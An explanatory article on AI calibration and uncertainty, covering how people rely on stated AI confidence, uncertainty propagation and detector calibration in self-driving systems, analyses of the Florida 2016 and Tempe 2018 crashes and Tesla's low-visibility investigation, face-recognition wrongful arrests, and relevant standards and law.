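Better calibration alone may not change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed participants a network's predictions about rain or loan repayment and asked whether they would cancel an outing or approve a loan. Recalibration cut the network's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But it had no clear effect on participants' trust in the network or on how closely their decisions followed its predictions.

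One possible reason is that people misjudge stated probabilities. Under prospect theory, a model of how people judge risks, they underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. With the settings Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 1% feels like 3.6%. When the researchers exaggerated the calibrated probabilities to compensate, participants' decisions followed the predictions more closely. This does not necessarily mean the decisions were better, and the displayed probabilities were no longer calibrated.

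People can learn to correct a miscalibrated system if they find out quickly when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 participants to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 trials. The table shows how often they judged correctly:

| AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
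| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. They had in effect recalibrated the AIs' confidence themselves, which was possible because it still ranked the answers well. A reversed ranking was much harder to overcome, and 44% of the participants in that group never learned to.

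Learning was unusually easy in the experiment. Feedback was immediate, and the confidences separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal judge would have been correct 97% of the time. In practice, a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a system that is rarely wrong makes few mistakes to learn from.

Seeing an AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence, and that the effect could persist after the AI was gone. For most participants, this made self-confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Reviewers are less useful as an independent check if their self-confidence follows the AI's.

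People don't always take good suggestions from an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right on only 49.8% of the questions, so they would probably have done better by accepting every answer. Those who were more confident beforehand were less likely to switch to a conflicting suggestion. Explanations of the AI's answers made participants more confident but no more accurate.

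## Overconfident perception as a safety problem

Self-driving car software usually works in stages. A detector finds objects in the readings from cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A tracker links the detections over time to estimate each object's speed. A predictor estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses the steering and braking.

Each stage works from the output of the one before it, so if the detector passes on only "plastic bag", the planner cannot apply its cost threshold to the possibility of a pedestrian.

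### Passing uncertainty through every stage

McAllister, Gal and colleagues argue in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that every stage of a self-driving system should take probabilities as inputs and pass probabilities on, so that the system commits to a decision only at the end. In their example, a self-driving car approaches an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception stage does not detect that the other car is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing.

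Suppose the perception stage gives "turning lane" a probability of 0.3, and that a car turns 90% of the time from that lane and 0.5% of the time from the other. If perception passes on only its top answer, "not in the turning lane", the predictor puts the chance of a turn at 0.005. If it passes on the probabilities, the predictor gets

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.005 \approx 0.27$$

and the planner has good reason to slow down. But if an overconfident perception stage gives "turning lane" only 0.001, the same calculation gives 0.006. Passing on probabilities helps only if they are roughly right.

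The same problem arises when a system combines sensors. Suppose the camera network gives an obstacle a probability of 0.2, and the radar returns a signal that is 20 times as likely with an obstacle as without one. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of 0.83. If the camera network had given a probability of 0.0001, the same radar signal would raise it only to 0.002. A confident mistake by one sensor can therefore outweigh good evidence from another. The calculation also assumes that the sensors err independently, but two cameras in the same fog have correlated errors.

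McAllister and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a hypothetical case and do not test it on a car. They acknowledge that passing many samples between stages may be too slow for real-time driving. Accounting for uncertainty can also make a forecast too vague to be useful. They note that a forecast made 3 to 10 seconds ahead, without considering how other drivers react to the car, could give every part of the road some chance of being occupied, so a planner that minimized only collision risk would never move the car.

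They prefer Bayesian networks to ensembles, partly because they doubt that engineers can combine ensemble uncertainties meaningfully across a pipeline. The later finding that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averages fairly well weakens that objection.

In a passage on distribution shift in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues similarly warned that a safety check may fail silently if it relies on a learned system. For example, if a check relies on a vision system that wrongly classifies a route as clear, the check will fail along with the driving software. In another example, a system that controls a power grid wrongly but confidently detects a power shortage in one region and overloads the grid.

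### Why calibration is harder to define for detectors

An image classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector reports a varying number of boxes, each with a class, a position and a confidence score. Researchers usually count a box as correct if its class is right and it overlaps a real object enough. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Its measured calibration depends on how much overlap researchers require, since a box around half a pedestrian may pass a loose standard and fail a strict one.

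Scores can also be right on average but wrong for certain boxes, such as small ones near the edge of the image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore extends the expected calibration error (ECE) to group boxes by position and size as well as score. Five bins for each of the five quantities (score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height) give 3,125 groups, so many will hold few boxes or none. Histogram binning mostly gave the best results when the correction used the score alone. When the correction also used position and size, smooth methods did better, probably because they need less data than a separate value for every group.

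These measures describe only the boxes that a detector reports. Suppose a detector reports ten boxes on a street with 15 pedestrians, each with a score of 0.9, and nine are correct. Its ECE is 0, although it missed six pedestrians, or 40% of them. Recalibration cannot help the missed pedestrians because they have no scores to adjust.

Researchers disagree about how to include such misses. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that most evaluation methods do not clearly explain how to count false detections, background and missed objects. It proposes evaluating in three steps: filtering out duplicate boxes, matching the rest to real objects, and calculating the calibration measure. Choices in either of the first two steps can change the result.

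*Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) shows how the Brier score can mislead. Suppose a detector's ten boxes have an average Brier score of 0.2. If it also reports 90 boxes in empty parts of the image, each with a confidence of 0.05, each extra box has a Brier score of only 0.0025, and the average improves about ninefold, to 0.02. Scoring only the reported boxes would leave out missed objects, so the paper scores only the real objects, and acknowledges that this ignores miscalibration on false detections.

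Average precision, the usual accuracy measure for detectors, does not show whether their confidence scores are calibrated. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) corrects a flaw in the measure but notes that the corrected version still ignores calibration, because it ranks the boxes of each class separately. Halving every pedestrian score would leave the corrected measure unchanged, but a car that accepted only boxes with scores above 0.5 would then discard every pedestrian. The paper also proposes a version that ranks all classes together, and reports that a simple calibration method improved detectors' results on this version.

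Engineers can also train detectors for calibration directly. *Beyond Classification* (2023) replaces the bins with a smooth estimate of calibration error that engineers can add to the training loss. Adding it consistently reduced calibration error for several detectors on three image collections, including the street scenes in Cityscapes.

Maps that give each patch of ground a probability of being occupied avoid some of the difficulty with missed objects. McAllister and colleagues discuss such maps and recommend judging their predictions by log probability. Even a patch that looks empty then gets a score, and the system receives a large penalty if it gives an occupied patch a probability near zero.

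### Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a truck's trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. McAllister and colleagues attribute the crash to a perception component that mistook the trailer's white side for the bright sky. This is the crash Kendall and Gal cited.

Official reports support a less specific account. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no record that the car's automation had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The car did not slow down, warn the driver or brake. The images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier event, so they cannot show how the camera network processed the trailer.

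The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the emergency braking did not respond. The system braked only if the camera and the radar agreed. The camera's software had learned to recognize vehicles from images of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not a valid target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The report also notes that the designers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms.

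Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more obstacles. Suppose each sensor alone recognizes 90% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, the system recognizes 81% of obstacles and raises false alarms in 0.01% of empty scenes. If either is enough, it recognizes 99% of obstacles but raises false alarms in about 2% of empty scenes.

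The system missed the trailer because of design choices. Neither agency reports the system's confidence about the trailer, so the crash is not evidence of miscalibration. NHTSA identified no defect. None of the manufacturers and suppliers it surveyed had designed emergency braking in models up to 2016 to handle crossing traffic, and a Mercedes it tested did not respond effectively either.

The driver was supposed to be the backup, but the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash* reports that the NTSB also found that Tesla's design permitted this overreliance.

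### Tempe, 2018

In the Tempe crash, the system detected the victim in good time. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the NTSB, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
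|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated objects classified as "other" as static. It therefore repeatedly lost the evidence that an object, whatever its class, was moving steadily across the road.

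The system normally limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph, a distance it travelled in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If the system had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, ordinary braking would have been enough.

The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a rule called action suppression then delayed braking for one second. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact.

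The timeline lists classes without probabilities, so it does not show whether the system was miscalibrated. The frequent changes suggest that no class was clearly ahead, but the predictor acted on a single label each time. This is close to the failure that McAllister and colleagues describe, in which a hard decision early in the pipeline discards information that a later stage needs. Keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changes is a simpler remedy, which Uber adopted after the crash.

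Other design choices contributed. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) quotes an NTSB finding that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that someone would cross if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified the victim as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety practices contributed.

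### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

An open NHTSA investigation more directly concerns whether a system can detect when its perception has become unreliable. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras, so the company added software to detect when poor visibility degrades them and to alert the driver. NHTSA began examining crashes in such conditions in October 2024 and upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

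NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis indicated that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

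The alleged defect resembles overconfidence, because the system continued to drive as if its view were adequate. But the documents describe missed detections and late warnings, and give no confidence scores to compare with accuracy. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla how the system identifies an obscured view, giving confidence scores and sensor monitoring as examples. It also asked how much time passes between the obstruction, its detection and the alert. The answers could help show whether the software was miscalibrated or had no suitable measure of uncertainty.

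A count of nine crashes is not enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA suspects that limitations in Tesla's data led to under-reporting, and it has asked for the mileage driven with FSD. Nobody can calculate how often the degradation detector fails without knowing how many journeys in fog or glare ended safely.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Face-recognition errors have led to arrests because people treated a similarity score as an identification. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a poor image from a shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. In *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported that the match document stated that it was an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. After the match, police showed a set of photographs to a security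 contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked Williams.

This second check was weak because the search had already selected someone who resembled the person in the video. Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a face match and a photo line-up. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face match or on a line-up that directly follows one.

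A match probability that is calibrated on test pairs can also be badly wrong in a search. Suppose half of the test pairs match and the system gives one pair a probability of 0.99, so the evidence favours a match by 99 to 1. If police search a million photographs of different people, and the culprit is equally likely to be any one of them, the odds that any particular photograph shows the culprit start at 1 to 999,999. The same evidence raises the probability to only about 0.01%. Poor images can increase the error, because face networks can place images of different people close together when the faces are unrecognizable. In the Williams case, however, better calibration would probably have changed little, because the police had disregarded an explicit written warning.

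### What standards and law require

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards from vehicle systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera network that fails in glare. Manufacturers who follow it try to identify the conditions that trigger such failures and to reduce the number of dangerous situations they have not anticipated. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. Under both, the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and neither sets a maximum expected calibration error (ECE).

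The EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and requires providers to state the accuracy and how they measured it. The article that sets these duties does not mention calibration. When police use face recognition, the Act requires two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules, so the accuracy duties do not apply to them directly.

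### Whether other improvements matter more

The crash reports partly support the view that accuracy, redundancy and testing matter more than calibration. A camera network trained on the sides of trailers might have recognized the one in Florida. In Tempe, keeping the tracking history would have addressed the central prediction failure without any change to the probabilities. The Tempe car also lacked redundancy, because the Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance was switched off during automated testing and Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car. McAllister and colleagues leave open whether engineers should work on better uncertainty estimates or better models.

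However, a system with redundant sensors still needs good uncertainty estimates to decide what to do when the sensors disagree. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation that Tesla switched off its radar because vision had become so good that radar added more noise than signal. Jalopnik objects that fog and glare have little effect on radar. Both points can be right. A noisy sensor makes decisions worse if the system gives it too much weight, but if the system has good estimates of how noisy each sensor is in each condition, it can ignore the radar in clear weather and rely on it in fog.

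Engineers can fix the failures they find in testing, but a car will eventually meet conditions they did not test, and it must then detect that its perception is unreliable. Calibration on ordinary images does not ensure this, because confidence can stay high in fog or on unfamiliar objects. Uncertainty estimates should therefore be tested in the conditions that cause failures, to check that uncertainty rises early enough for the car to slow down or the driver to take over.

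Better uncertainty estimates could also ease the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. The designers of the systems involved in the Florida and Tempe crashes accepted slower or less frequent braking to avoid braking unnecessarily. A system that distinguishes real hazards from false ones more reliably can brake earlier without more false alarms. This requires better perception or better ranking, because recalibration alone is not enough.
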